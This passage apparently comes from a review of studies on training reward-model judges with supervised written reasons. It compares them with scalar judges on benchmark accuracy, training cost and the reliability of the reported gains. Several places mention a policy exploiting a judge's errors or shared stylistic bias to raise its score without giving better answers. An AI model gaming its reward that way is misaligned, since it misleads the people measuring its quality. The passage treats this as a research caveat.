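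Both studies are also weaker tests of whether sound reasons prevent exploitation because they use DPO. The judge chooses the training pairs in advance, so the policy can't keep searching for new responses that exploit the judge's errors, as it can with PPO or GRPO.

### Are written reasons needed at all?

Some scalar reward models score highly even though they don't generate reasons. On RewardBench, the 27B version of Skywork's scalar model scores 93.8%, compared with 87.2% for the 8B version of STEP-GRM. On RM-Bench, which is designed to penalise judges that rely on style, the scalar model scores 67.3% and STEP-GRM 75.7%. Part of the scalar model's RewardBench score may therefore come from stylistic cues.

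In the results reported for RationaleRM, the same Skywork model averaged 67.8% across RM-Bench and JudgeBench, nine points less than the verdict-only 14B model. Supervising the reasons added another six points, a smaller difference than the nine-point gap. But that gap also reflects different base models and training data, so it doesn't measure the value of written reasons alone.

The judge's size also matters. RM-NLHF was more accurate than the scalar models at 32B but not at 7B, so a good scalar model may be the better choice for a developer who can run only a small judge.

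STEP-GRM is the only one of these studies that compares policies trained with scalar reward models to policies trained with a judge whose reasons were supervised. The policy trained with its 8B judge scored 1.7 points higher in quality than the one trained with Skywork, a scalar model. That is a modest gain, given that the judge has to write an evaluation of every pair.

### What it costs

RM-NLHF is the only one of these methods with a published breakdown of training time. Each reward-model training step took 196 seconds at 7B, 26% more than the 156 seconds for verdict-only training. At 32B, each step took 766 seconds, 17% more than the 655 seconds for verdict-only training.

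These figures assume that the system scores some critiques while the reward model is still writing others. If scoring starts only after all the critiques are written, the increases are 85% and 33%. Comparing critiques with human ones takes nearly two minutes per step at either size. The 32B model takes more than six minutes to write its evaluations, so almost all of the comparison can happen during that time, while the 7B model finishes writing in about a minute and a half. Overlapping the work saves time but doesn't reduce the bill for the outside model that compares the critiques.

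Most of this extra work ends once the reward model is trained. RationaleRM, RM-NLHF, R-Align and STEP-GRM don't need reference rationales or a second judge during policy training. C2 still needs extra computation at that stage because it writes a rubric before each verdict.

Any judge that writes evaluations also takes more compute to use than a scalar model. Wang and colleagues rank the policy's responses in a double-elimination tournament, where a response drops out after two losses. Ranking eight responses this way takes at least 14 written comparisons, whereas a scalar model outputs only eight numbers.

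### How far to trust the gains

The three studies that change only the judge's reward provide four comparisons of policies, because R-Align tested two sizes. Supervising the reasons produced the better overall result in all four, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if supervision made no difference. This is encouraging but not conclusive, especially since researchers are more likely to publish a new method when it works.

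None of the five studies reports how much results vary when the same policy training is repeated. Kawabata and Sugawara trained their reward models three times but report no spread for the policies' results. RationaleRM's confidence intervals describe the uncertainty in testing finished policies, and a second training run could change the results by more than those intervals indicate. The seven-point gain in creative writing is more likely to reappear if training is repeated than R-Align's two-point average gain.

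Most of the evidence also relies on language models as graders. If the grader and the reward model both score certain phrasing higher, the policy can score higher without giving people better answers. R-Align's results suggest that this shared bias doesn't explain all of the gain, since its policies also beat the verdict-only ones on tests with checkable answers, by 1.7 points at 8B and 1.2 at 14B. The gains were larger on the tests graded by language models, at 2.7 and 4.3 points.

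In each case, the team that developed the method also tested it, and no other team has yet repeated the comparison between training with supervised reasons and training on verdicts alone.

Training length could also matter. In the experiment with small reasoning judges, policies improved at first and got worse later. RM-NLHF's policies trained for only 100 steps. With longer training, its lead could grow if the verdict-only judge is easier to exploit, or disappear if the policy learns to exploit both judges.
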